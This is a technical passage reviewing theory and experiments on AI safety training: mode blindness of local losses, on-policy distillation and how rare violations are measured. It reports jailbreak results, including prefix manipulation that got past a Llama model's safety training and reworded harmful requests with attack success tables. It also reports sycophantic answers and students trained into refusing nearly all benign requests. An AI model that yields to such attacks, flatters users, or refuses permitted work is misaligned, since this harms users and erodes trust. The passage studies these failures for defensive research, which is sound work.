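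The benefit comes from combining several noise levels. Luo and Hashemi study data in which each point follows one of two opposite regression lines, and show that at any single noise level, the gradient for the mixture weights still tends to zero as the lines separate. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) adds a second loss that trains the model to classify which noise level a sample came from. The correct classification probabilities depend on the mixture weights even where the scores hardly do.

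### Visible tokens that settle the mode

For text, hiding tokens plays a role similar to adding noise. Cai and Shi study training in which a model jointly predicts a randomly chosen set of hidden tokens from the visible ones. Pseudolikelihood is the case with exactly one hidden token.

The condition for separate modes is *mode pinning*. The outputs divide into two modes, each with probability at least $c_0$. For any set of $m$ visible tokens, where $m$ is above some threshold, seeing those tokens in text from one mode leaves the other mode a probability of at most $e^{-\kappa m}$, except in a fraction $e^{-c_1 m}$ of cases. The remaining doubt about the mode shrinks exponentially as more tokens become visible. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every large set of positions, so it fails if some long stretch of text, such as boilerplate, reads the same in both modes.

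To isolate errors in mode weight, Cai and Shi compare distributions that are identical within each mode. Suppose the model $p$ gives the first mode weight $w$ and the target $r$ gives it weight $\omega$. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the first mode given the visible tokens differ between $p$ and $r$ by the same factor, whatever those tokens are. If the factor is 10 and the odds are even under one distribution, they are 10 to 1 under the other, and the predictions for the hidden tokens differ a lot. If the odds are already $10^{12}$ to 1 under one and $10^{13}$ to 1 under the other, the predictions barely differ.

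The chain rule for KL divergence makes this exact. If no output belongs to both modes, the global error depends only on the two weights:

$$w \ln \frac{w}{\omega} + (1-w) \ln \frac{1-w}{1-\omega} = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{vis}} \,\|\, r_{\text{vis}}) + \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y_{\text{hid}} \mid y_{\text{vis}}) \,\|\, r(y_{\text{hid}} \mid y_{\text{vis}})\big)\Big].$$

The first term on the right measures how differently $p$ and $r$ distribute the visible tokens. Training conditions on those tokens, so the loss includes only the second term, which covers the hidden tokens. The first term accounts for almost the entire error when the visible tokens nearly determine the mode, while the second term does when no tokens are visible.

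The theorem on mode blindness puts a number on the loss that remains. Let $c$ be the smaller of $c_1$ and $\kappa$, and suppose that at least $m$ tokens are always visible, with $m$ above the threshold. Then for all weights between $c_0/2$ and $1 - c_0/2$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{6}{c_0^2}\, e^{-cm}.$$

Within that range, some distribution gives a mode a weight that is wrong by at least $(1-c_0)/2$. With $c_0 = 0.1$, $c = 0.04$ and 1,000 visible tokens, a weight can be wrong by 0.45 while the loss is at most $2.5 \times 10^{-15}$. The tensorisation constants of such distributions must therefore grow exponentially too.

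In the main theorem, the contexts come from the data. In on-policy training they come from the model, and an appendix proves a similar bound for that case, with a constant of at most $16/c_0^4$ in place of $6/c_0^2$. Both versions require the reference distribution to give each mode a weight of at least $c_0$. A safety target deliberately makes the violating mode rare, so $c_0$ has to be small, which makes the bound loose. If the target gives that mode a weight of 0.00001, the on-policy constant may be as large as $1.6 \times 10^{21}$, and with $c = 0.04$ the bound stays above 1 until about 1,200 tokens are visible. For short outputs with a rare bad mode, the theorem is therefore almost uninformative, and the local error has to be calculated directly.

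### A billion steps to halve an error

Cai and Shi also calculate how much information about the mode weights remains. If a context gives the first mode probability $\pi$, the remaining uncertainty about the mode is $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 for an even split and close to zero when the context nearly determines the mode. Let $U$ be the average of this quantity over contexts. For small errors in the mode weight, the loss is the global error multiplied by $U/(w(1-w))$, where $w$ is the true weight. This result doesn't depend on mode pinning. With two equal modes the factor is $4U$. In exact calculations for 98 settings, including some with larger errors, the ratio of the loss to the global error stayed between $4.000U$ and $4.408U$.

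The same quantity predicts the speed of training. In Cai and Shi's optimisation test, each output has 63 binary tokens and comes from one of two equally likely modes. In one mode about 90% of the tokens take the first value, and in the other about 90% take the second. Cai and Shi fixed the distribution within each mode and trained only the log-odds of the mode weight. They started the weight at 0.4 and used a learning rate of 0.1. The correct weight was 0.5.

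When 31 tokens were visible in every training example, $U$ was $6.2 \times 10^{-9}$. At that value, halving the error is predicted to take $\ln 2/(0.1\,U)$, or 1.11 billion, steps. After 100,000 steps, gradient descent had moved the weight from 0.4 to 0.400006. Five runs on random batches also did not halve the error within 100,000 steps.

They then left only one token visible in 10% of the examples. A single token gives odds of 9 to 1 between the modes, so the remaining uncertainty is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Averaged over all examples, $U$ rises to 0.009, and the predicted time falls to 770 steps. Gradient descent took 776, and the runs on random batches took a median of 900.

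The slow schedule in this test still hid half of each output. Pseudolikelihood would hide only one of the 63 tokens, and the same formula then predicts on the order of $10^{16}$ steps. Changing which tokens are hidden is therefore a possible remedy. But the test was artificially simple, since the model could learn only the weight.

### Twenty tokens and a rare violating mode

A small example shows what happens when the violating mode is rare. Each output has 20 binary tokens and breaks the rule if 11 or more are ones. The model first picks a mode, choosing the compliant one with probability 0.99 and the violating one with probability 0.01. In the compliant mode each token is independently 0 with probability 0.9, and in the violating mode each is independently 1 with probability 0.9. The violation probability is 0.01 to within one part in ten thousand. The target keeps both modes unchanged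 but reduces the weight of the violating mode to 0.00001.

A typical violating output has 18 ones and two zeros. Hide one of its ones, and the remaining 19 tokens include 17 ones and two zeros. Each visible one multiplies the odds of the violating mode by 9 and each zero divides them by 9, so the odds are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 9^{17-2} \approx 2 \times 10^{12} \text{ to } 1.$$

Under the target, the odds that the text comes from the violating mode are about 2 billion to 1. Under both distributions, the text almost certainly comes from that mode, and the hidden token is a 1 with probability about 0.9. The two probabilities differ by $4 \times 10^{-10}$, even though the target makes the mode 1,000 times rarer.

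The conditionals disagree noticeably only when the visible tokens are close to evenly split.

| Ones among the 19 visible tokens | Share of the model's contexts | Probability of a 1, model | Probability of a 1, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.000004 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| 11 | 0.000003 | 0.804 | 0.106 |
| 12 | 0.000014 | 0.899 | 0.397 |
| 13 | 0.000069 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
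| 17 | 0.0029 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The global error is 0.059. The local error, summed over the 20 positions, is 0.00023, about 250 times smaller. More than 98% of the local error comes from contexts with 11 or 12 ones, which occur only in outputs with 11 to 13 ones, or about one sample in 41,000. A batch of 1,000 samples will usually contain no such outputs, so the trainer will usually measure a local error of almost zero.

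Longer outputs make the problem much worse. With 40 tokens and the same noise, the global error is still 0.059, but the local error falls to $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$, about 15,000 times smaller than with 20 tokens.

A direct penalty on nearby violations has a different problem. Changing one token of a typical violating output gives an output with 17 or 19 ones, which also breaks the rule. Only violations with exactly 11 ones have an allowed one-edit neighbour, and those make up about one in 19,000 of the violating mode's outputs. For all other violations, every choice at each position breaks the rule, so the conditional probabilities of the violating choices always add up to 1. Changing the conditionals therefore cannot lower the penalty on these outputs.

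The expected penalty still equals the violation probability, 0.01. Whether training on this penalty would lower that probability depends on how the trainer computes the gradient.

### Two parts of the gradient

An on-policy loss depends on the model's parameters $\theta$ in two ways. They determine the loss $\ell_\theta(y)$ of each sample, and they determine how likely the model is to produce that sample. The gradient of the expected loss has a part for each:

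$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[\ell_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

The first part keeps the samples fixed and changes the conditionals around them. The second part keeps each sample's loss fixed and makes high-loss samples less likely.

The objective of Ahmed and colleagues is an expectation over the model's own samples, so its full gradient has both parts. Standard differentiation software applied to their printed algorithm returns only the first part, because drawing discrete tokens has no derivative. In their GPT-2 experiment, the samples came from a fixed collection, so the gradient had no second part.

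In the 20-token example, the surrogate around a typical violating sample gives allowed outputs a total probability of about 7 in a million, so the pseudo-semantic loss is 11.8. Around a typical compliant sample, the loss is below one millionth. If the trainer can adjust only the weight $w$ of the violating mode, the second part of the gradient is the difference between the average losses in the two modes, about 11.8. The first part is about 0.001, roughly 10,000 times smaller. Almost all of it comes from samples with 11 to 13 ones, which make up one in 41,000 samples. At a typical violating sample, the first part is about $3 \times 10^{-9}$.

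So the local loss contains a strong signal about the mode weight, but an implementation loses nearly all of it if it treats the samples as fixed. To keep it, a trainer can add a term that multiplies each sample's loss by the gradient of its log-probability.

Reinforcement learning uses the second part by design. If every violation earns a reward of −1 and everything else earns 0, the reward of a given output does not depend on the parameters, so the first part is zero. The gradient lowers the probability of each violating sample as a whole, including the probability of entering the violating mode. In the example, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the mode weight is close to −1. A batch of 1,000 contains about ten violating samples, enough to estimate the gradient's direction. If the mode is much rarer, the batch may not contain the violations this method needs.

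### Making a bad mode harmless from inside

Training doesn't have to reduce a violating mode's weight if it can make the mode's outputs harmless, and the first part of the gradient can do this. At a typical violating sample in the example, the derivative of the pseudo-semantic loss with respect to each token's probability of being a 1 is about 4.5, which is a strong push towards zeros at every position. If training lowered the probability of a 1 within the violating mode from 0.9 to 0.3, only 1.7% of that mode's outputs would still break the rule. The violation probability would fall from 0.01 to about 0.00017, even though the mode's weight stayed at 0.01.

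This works because the surrogate also covers outputs many edits away from the sample. The penalty on one-edit neighbours has no gradient at that sample. Matching the target's conditionals would not help either, because the target leaves the conditionals inside the violating mode unchanged.

Whether small changes can make a real violation harmless depends on the rule. If the rule bans a list of words, replacing those words is enough. But instructions for making a poison may remain dangerous after many small changes. It would be strange to train a model to write instructions with enough errors to be useless, and a refusal would be better, but refusals lie in another mode.

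### Parameters shared between modes

Cai and Shi's theorem concerns what a loss can distinguish when the distribution can be changed freely. A neural network's distribution cannot be changed as freely. The network uses the same parameters in every context, so training it to change tokens inside a mode may also change how often it enters that mode.

Suppose the 20-token model had one adjustable parameter, which multiplied each output's probability by a fixed factor for every 1 it contained, before rescaling the total to 1. With a factor of one half, the probability of a 1 within the violating mode falls only from 0.9 to 0.82. But a typical violating output has 18 ones and a typical compliant output has two, so the violating mode loses far more probability, and its weight drops from 0.01 to about 0.0000002. In this model, a moderate local change inside the mode makes the whole mode about 55,000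 times rarer. The same factor also changes the allowed outputs, making ones about half as common in the compliant mode.

A more flexible network might instead learn to write fewer ones only after the text already contains many of them, which would leave the first few tokens, and hence the choice of mode, almost unchanged. The local loss favours neither solution, so the outcome depends on the architecture, the starting point and the optimiser. Cai and Shi list restricted model classes and realistic optimisers among the open questions, since their optimisation test fixed everything except the weight.

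Ahmed and colleagues measured a fall in toxicity, but this does not show whether GPT-2 entered toxic modes less often or entered them just as often and used milder words.

### Modes in natural text

Real text may not have modes as sharp as those in the theorem. Cai and Shi looked for evidence of such modes in two pairs of datasets, Python code against English web pages and German against English. They estimated how uncertain a predictor remains about which dataset a random stretch of text came from, with the text divided into GPT-2 tokens. For stretches of one to eight tokens, they compared the scores of simple statistical language models. For 12 to 1,024 tokens, they trained classifiers on counts of tokens and pairs of tokens.

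For code and web pages, the estimated uncertainty fell by a factor of about 183 as the number of visible tokens rose from one to 1,024. For German and English, it fell by a factor of about 91 as the number rose from one to 256. Between 12 and 256 tokens, a power law fitted the classifiers' estimates better than an exponential did, with exponents from −0.94 to −1.15, so doubling the number of visible tokens roughly halved the uncertainty.

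If this pattern held for the modes that matter in safety training, mode blindness would be much milder than in the theorem. The loss is proportional to the remaining uncertainty, so a 183-fold drop in uncertainty would make an error in mode weight about 183 times slower to correct. But in the test with 63 binary tokens, going from one visible token to 31 reduced the uncertainty by a factor of 14 million.

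Cai and Shi acknowledge that their estimates depend on the predictors, and that a better classifier might answer the question from fewer tokens. They excluded seven of the 36 classifier measurements, all with 512 or 1,024 visible tokens, because the error on new text was more than twice the estimated uncertainty. A power law fits better over the remaining range, but this doesn't establish whether the true uncertainty declines exponentially.

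The dataset a text comes from is also only a proxy for its mode. A web page about programming can contain code, and a Python file can contain long English comments, so some passages remain ambiguous however good the classifier is. Safety trainers care more about the difference between refusals and harmful answers to the same prompt. If a model often begins with a refusal and then gives part of the forbidden instructions, many contexts will leave the mode uncertain, and local training will still have some influence on the modes' relative weights. If the model always either refuses outright or answers in full, a few visible words may be enough to identify the mode with near certainty.

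## Next-token corrections along the model's own outputs

Single-position conditionals carry almost no information about mode weights, because the text on both sides of a token usually shows whether a long output is a refusal or a harmful answer. But a left-to-right model has to choose between the two before any of that text exists. Training can therefore be local in a second sense. The model writes an output, and at each token the trainer compares the model's next-token conditional with the target's, given only the *prefix*, the tokens written so far.

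### The divergences add up exactly

Both the model $p$ and the target $r$ are products of next-token conditionals, so the log-ratio of their probabilities for an output is a sum over positions:

$$\log \frac{p(y)}{r(y)} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{r(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}.$$

Now average both sides over outputs from $p$. The left side becomes the global error. In the term for position $t$, averaging over the token $y_t$ while the prefix stays fixed gives the KL divergence between the two next-token conditionals. Averaging over prefixes then gives the chain rule, which the proof for independent tokens already used:

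$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \,\|\, r(\cdot \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

This is an equality, so there is no tensorisation constant to estimate, no matter how strongly the tokens depend on one another, and the earlier bound on the violation probability applies with $C = 1$.

The difficulty moves to the target. Let $v(c)$ be the probability that the original model $p_0$ breaks the rule after writing the prefix $c$. For the target that divides the probability of violations by 1,000, the next-token conditional is

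$$r(y_t \mid c) = p_0(y_t \mid c)\, \frac{1 - 0.999\, v(c, y_t)}{1 - 0.999\, v(c)}.$$

Suppose the original model opens with "Sure" 10% of the time, half of those outputs break the rule, and no other outputs do. The target then opens with "Sure" about 5.3% of the time. To compute that number, the trainer needs $v$, which is again the intractable sum over continuations. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds the same problem when a student has to reconcile several teachers, because the best compromise multiplies each token's score by a sum over everything that could follow it.

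Trainers usually avoid the sum by using a second language model, the teacher, as the target, because its next-token conditionals take only one pass to compute. Training a student on its own outputs to match a teacher is called *on-policy distillation*.

Like the earlier theorems, the chain rule holds for each prompt separately and does not constrain the model on new ones. It also concerns an expectation over the student's outputs, which a batch of samples only estimates. Suppose the student assigns probability 0.0001 to an opening token that leads to a violation, while the teacher assigns it 0.0000001. A trainer who compares the two models over the whole vocabulary finds a divergence of 0.0006 at the first position in every sample. A trainer who compares them only on the sampled token will usually not see the dangerous token in a batch of 1,000 samples. Neither trainer can detect errors further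 along an unlikely branch until a sample enters that branch.

### Where the mode weight shows up

In the two-token example with $d = 0.01$, the model splits the modes 60:40 instead of evenly. When it generates from left to right, it makes 99% of the global error at the first token, where it chooses between the modes. Given the first token, the second conditional is nearly right. The errors in the two single-position conditionals, each conditioned on the other token, added up to only about a fiftieth of the global error.

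With 20 tokens, the mode takes longer to become clear. In the earlier example, the model enters the violating mode with probability 0.01 and the target does so with probability 0.00001. Both modes produce ones and zeros, so the first token is only weak evidence of which mode was chosen.

| Positions | Next-token divergence |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.0026 |
| 3–7 | 0.0457 |
| 8–10 | 0.0082 |
| 11–20 | 0.0026 |
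| Total | 0.0591 |

The first ten tokens account for 96% of the error. After that, the prefix nearly always identifies the mode, and the conditionals agree as closely as the single-position ones did.

This does not conflict with the theorem on mode blindness, which Cai and Shi also prove for any fixed number of modes. The theorem assumes that many tokens are visible in every training context, but generation starts with none. Next-token training would have the same blindness if the trainer skipped the beginning of each output.

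Real models also seem to make such choices within a few tokens. *Blink of an eye* (2025) uses the term "critical windows" for the few steps of generation in which a feature of the final output appears, and gives examples from image generators and language models. It cites work in which manipulating the first few tokens was enough to get past a Llama model's safety training.

### Compounding errors

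Researchers in robotics studied training on a model's own outputs before language models made it common. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert. If it trains only on situations the expert has met, one mistake can lead it into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the program errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the program's expected total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. In an example they take from Kääriäinen, a program continues a sequence from its own previous output. A mistake makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake reverses it. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100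 steps, an average of 4.7 outputs are wrong, compared with 0.1 if the program always saw a correct history.

Now suppose the program errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The excess cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, which is linear in $T$ when the expert can recover quickly from any mistake. If the expert cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

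Their algorithm, DAgger, runs the current program, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the program reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains on all of it. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, one of the resulting programs meets the linear bound up to a constant, where $\epsilon$ is the error of the best single program on all the data collected. The proof assumes unlimited samples in each round and a bounded, strongly convex loss, and neural networks don't have such a loss.

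On-policy training improves safety less than the change from a quadratic to a linear error bound suggests. An output either breaks the rule or doesn't, so its total loss is at most 1. Even a student trained on the teacher's outputs departs from a deterministic teacher with probability at most $T\epsilon$, so its violation probability exceeds the teacher's by at most $T\epsilon$. On-policy training improves on this bound only through $u$, the probability that one wrong token leads to a violation even if the teacher writes the rest.

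Later theory also weakened the general case against learning from fixed expert data. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a result by Foster and colleagues that the error of maximum likelihood training on the expert's outputs does not explicitly depend on length if the model class contains the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) notes that errors grow with length again if the class doesn't contain the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) adds that access to the expert during training somewhat reduces this growth in practice.

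Noise in the expert's actions is another reason to train on-policy. Sriraman and colleagues prove that if the expert takes a random action with probability $\eta$ at each of $T$ steps, the number of samples required to match the clean expert from fixed data grows like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. For 5% noise and 1,000 steps, that factor is about $10^{22}$. If the noise distribution is known, the number of samples their on-policy method needs grows only with the square of $T$.

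### The terms that most updates leave out

A trainer who wants to reduce the global error has to differentiate the chain rule, and the prefixes in it come from the model in training. Let $\delta_t$ be the log-ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's for the token sampled at position $t$. The gradient of the full divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(\delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_n\big)\, \nabla \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big].$$

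Each token affects its own log-ratio and all later ones, because it helps determine which prefixes the model reaches. Most implementations keep only the token's own log-ratio, $\delta_t$. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this token-wise update as unbiased for the divergence at a fixed prefix, but generally biased for the divergence between whole outputs. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain that trainers accept the bias because the worst-case bound on the variance grows with the square of the output length for the token-wise update, but with the fourth power for the full one. Applying a discount factor between 0 and 1 to the later terms gives updates between these two.

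The omission can be harmless for mode weights. In the two-token example, the derivative of the global error with respect to the weight of 00 is 0.401, and holding the prefixes fixed changes it by less than 0.001. The same step removed nearly all of the pseudo-semantic loss's signal about the mode weight, because that loss's contexts included the later tokens.

The omitted terms matter when the two models agree much better after some tokens than after others. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that the full gradient at a prefix equals the token-wise gradient towards an altered teacher. The altered teacher's probability for each token is the original probability multiplied by $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the divergence that remains after that token, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a teacher refuses a harmless request 20%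 of the time. Refusals are short and formulaic, so $D$ might be 0.5 after the opening of a refusal and 5 after the opening of a helpful answer. With these values, the altered teacher refuses 96% of the time.

They observed the effect with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, both from the Qwen3 family. The 6,000 training prompts were half harmful and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests, but after training with the full, unbiased gradient, the student refused nearly all requests, both benign and harmful. The token-wise updates did better, moving both refusal rates towards the teacher's. The alteration disappears once the continuations match, but in one of their theoretical examples, matching them takes time exponential in the square of the output length.

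Token-wise training has its own kind of failure, in which the trainer keeps a bad student over a good one. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) gives an example with two candidate students and two-step outputs. The bad student often reaches a state where the good student would do badly, but the good student rarely reaches that state itself. If the trainer judges both on the bad student's outputs, the bad student looks better and the trainer keeps it. Liu, Wei and Zimmert address this by giving less weight to prefixes that the candidate would rarely write itself.

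Both updates have a further weakness when the teacher comes second in the divergence, as in the chain rule above. The gradient on a token's score is then proportional to the student's probability for that token. Suppose the student opens with "Sure" 99.9% of the time and "Sorry" 0.1%, while the teacher says "Sorry" 99% of the time. The token-wise gradient on the score for "Sorry" is 0.011, but it would be 0.989 with the teacher first. Strauss and colleagues prove that the difference in training time can be exponential, and that an equal mixture of the two divergences avoids the slowdown.

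The choice of update affects where training goes and how fast, but the chain rule applies to any resulting model. A trainer can measure the expected divergence on fresh outputs from the final model, and a small value bounds the global error regardless of which update was used.

### Matching the answer to a clean prompt

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use a frozen copy of the model as its teacher. In the sycophancy task, the student gets a multiple-choice question with an added remark such as "I think it's B", where B is wrong, and the teacher gets the question alone. Only the student writes an answer. For each token in it, the trainer computes the log-ratio between the student's probability given the prompt with the remark and the teacher's probability given the question alone, and updates the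 student to reduce that ratio.

By the chain rule, the expected sum of these log-ratios is the KL divergence from the student's answers under the perturbed prompt to the original model's answers under the clean prompt. The supervised fine-tuning baseline has the teacher answer the clean prompts once and trains the student to reproduce those answers after the perturbed prompts.

The sycophancy tests used three models (Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b) and 2,000 questions held out from training. Before training, the models chose the wrong answer suggested by the user 15.4% of the time on average. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 11.2%, and on-policy training to 8.1%. Much of what remains after training is ordinary error, since a model sometimes picks the same wrong option without any hint. Excluding those cases, the hint accounts for 9.7 percentage points before training, 5.5 after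 supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 after on-policy training.

The student saw harmful requests reworded to get past its refusals, while the teacher saw the plain versions, which it refuses. Han and colleagues trained on 100 requests, then tested each model on 83 requests outside the training set, using an attacker adapted to that model. A request counted as broken if any of 40 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | On-policy training |
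|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% broken | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% broken | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% broken | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The abstract gives a defence rate of about 99% for on-policy training and 87% for supervised fine-tuning. The introduction instead gives 87% as the share of requests the attacker broke against supervised fine-tuning. That figure must be a defence rate, because the attacker broke an average of only 9.6% of requests across the individual models, and a defence rate of about 90% would fit the table better. The results section gives a different average, 5% broken. On-policy training does better in every version, but with 83 requests, even a model with no failures could have a true failure rate of up to 4.4%.

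The third task tests whether a model volunteers a warning, for example that whole cherry tomatoes can choke a small child. During training, the teacher's prompt included the relevant safety fact and the student's did not. The training facts concerned medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, and the test facts concerned children, animals and the outdoors. On-policy training beat supervised fine-tuning on two of three models and matched it on the third. This is evidence that the training transfers to new kinds of prompts, which the chain rule cannot guarantee. However, the judge also accepted refusals as safe. On a companion set of harmless questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 because it refused more of them.

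The loss of capability is not "minimal" for every model, despite the title. The following scores are from models trained to resist reworded harmful requests.

| Model and test | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, following instructions | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, graduate-level science | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
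| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points in both science and mathematics. On-policy training did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning in most cases, but a developer could not ignore such losses.

The update only partly follows the full gradient. For sycophancy, Han and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.9, so a token's update weights the log-ratio ten tokens later by 35% and the one fifty tokens later by 0.5%. They list no discount for the other two tasks, where the update appears to be purely token-wise. In the sycophancy and warning tests, the model generated the most probable token at each step, so the tests measured one output per prompt rather than the violation probability.

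### Correcting fifty tokens

On-policy training can be even more local if it corrects only part of the vocabulary. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) argue that few tokens matter for safety and that changing the probabilities of the rest damages other abilities. Their teacher is the original model with a fixed vector added to its internal activations, which makes it refuse everything, including harmless requests. They collect its refusals to 160 harmless requests and keep the 50 tokens whose probability the vector raises most consistently, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". The student then answers 100 harmful requests, and at each position the loss sums $p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{r(a)}$ over only these 50 tokens $a$.

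The share of harmful answers, averaged over seven test sets, fell from 2.87% to 0.91% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.59% to 1.48% on Qwen2.5-7B. On two Llama models it fell much less, from 5.26% to 4.06% and from 3.75% to 3.54%. Average scores on general tests changed by less than one point on all four models.

The chain rule gives no guarantee here, because a sum over part of the vocabulary is not a KL divergence. Each term is smallest when the student's probability is $1/e$, or about 37%, of the teacher's. If the teacher assigns "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the student assigns it 0.33 rather than 0.9. The loss is also averaged over the length of each output instead of summed, so the opening of a 500-token harmful answer counts 1/25 as much as the opening of a 20-token refusal. The update also ignores later tokens. Because of both the averaging and this omission, it does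 not follow the gradient of the full divergence.

Rescaling the 50 probabilities to sum to 1 would make the sum a proper divergence. When Li, An and colleagues tried this, harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B fell further, to 0.21%, but its general score dropped by three points. They kept the version without rescaling, which seems sensible when the student should not fully imitate the teacher.

The choice of tokens matters. Selecting them using outputs from the unmodified Llama-3-8B produced a list of mostly formatting marks, such as line breaks. Training on that list raised the share of harmful answers on one test set from 1% to 75%. The paper attributes this failure to the model's original safety training, which mainly affected the first few tokens of an answer.

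### Borrowing safety from another model

The teacher can also be a different model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more capable student could acquire the robustness of SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten unsafe web text before training on it. SafeLM is weak at general tasks, but it remains safe after further training on unrelated data, which often undoes ordinary safety training.

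The student, SmolLM2, is an ordinary model the same size as SafeLM. It wrote continuations of safety-related texts, and SafeLM supervised each token. A second loss on ordinary conversations preserved the student's other abilities. All the versions the researchers compared were safe at first, averaging at most 2.6% harmful answers. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems and tested it again.

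| Version | Harmful answers after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| SafeLM itself | 0.80% |
| Student, on-policy from SafeLM | 5.16% |
| Student, ordinary safety training | 14.16% |
| Student, on SafeLM's own outputs | 15.47% |
| Student, on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 15.82% |

Both the teacher and the training method seem to matter. But the version trained on SafeLM's own outputs also reversed the direction of the divergence, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prefixes' source. The advantage shrank on larger Llama students, where the rates of harmful answers after mathematics training were 11.6% and 11.9%, compared with 18.7% and 16.7% for ordinary safety training. It disappeared when at least a fifth of the later training data was harmful.

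For the SmolLM2 student, Shang and colleagues compared the two models only on the student's $k$ most likely tokens, after rescaling both sets of probabilities to sum to 1. This brings back a form of mode blindness at the first token. Suppose $k = 2$, the student opens with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Okay" 40%, and the teacher gives them 0.6% and 0.4% and otherwise says "Sorry". After rescaling, the two distributions are identical and the loss is zero, while the true divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. A larger $k$ makes this less likely, but a guarantee would have to include the probability outside the top $k$ tokens. As with the pseudo-semantic loss, ordinary differentiation of their objective treats the samples as fixed, so the update is only token-wise.

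### Teachers on unfamiliar prefixes

A student that matches its teacher perfectly breaks the rule as often as the teacher does. Many methods create the teacher by adding safety instructions to the student's prompt. *PolicyAlign* (2026), for example, gives the teacher a written policy and puts the student first in the divergence to discourage it from outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability. A teacher made this way may be hardly safer than the student. In tests by Li, An and colleagues, a safety prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's share of harmful answers only from 4.59% to 4.46%, whereas adding the vector lowered it to zero.

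In on-policy training, the teacher must also judge prefixes it would rarely write. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck repeating text, and the teacher, given the same repetitions, also predicts more of them. The log-ratios are then close to zero even though the output is worthless. *EOPSA* (2026) describes the same problem in safety training. Once the student has begun a harmful answer, the teacher's supervision collapses later in the response, even though the teacher has been instructed to refuse.

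Neither case violates the chain rule. If the teacher rarely starts harmful answers but readily continues them, the divergence is large at the opening and small afterwards, and the total is still correct. But nearly all of the useful correction then has to come from the few tokens where the answer could still have been harmless. If training leaves some probability of a harmful opening, the teacher's later corrections don't steer the student away from the harmful answer, and in Ross and colleagues' terms, $u$ is close to its maximum of 1.

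## Violations too rare for the model to sample

Training that corrects a model near its own outputs cannot act directly on a violation until the model samples an output close to it. This applies to both one-edit copies and next-token comparisons. Mode blindness is a separate limit, which persists even when the model samples the violating mode.

### What clean samples can establish

If a violation has probability $v$ per sample, the chance that it appears at least once in $N$ samples is $1-(1-v)^N$. When $v$ is one in a million, 100,000 samples give a chance of about 9.5%. A training run of that size will probably never sample the violation, but a model that answers a billion requests will produce it about 1,000 times.

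Clean samples limit how common violations can be. If the probability of a violation were $3/N$, the chance of $N$ clean samples in a row would be about $e^{-3}$, or 5%, so $3/N$ is a 95% upper bound. After 100,000 clean samples, the bound is 0.00003, which still allows 30,000 violations in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean samples. A model has a 95% chance of producing that many in a row only if its true violation probability is below about 1.7 in 100 million.

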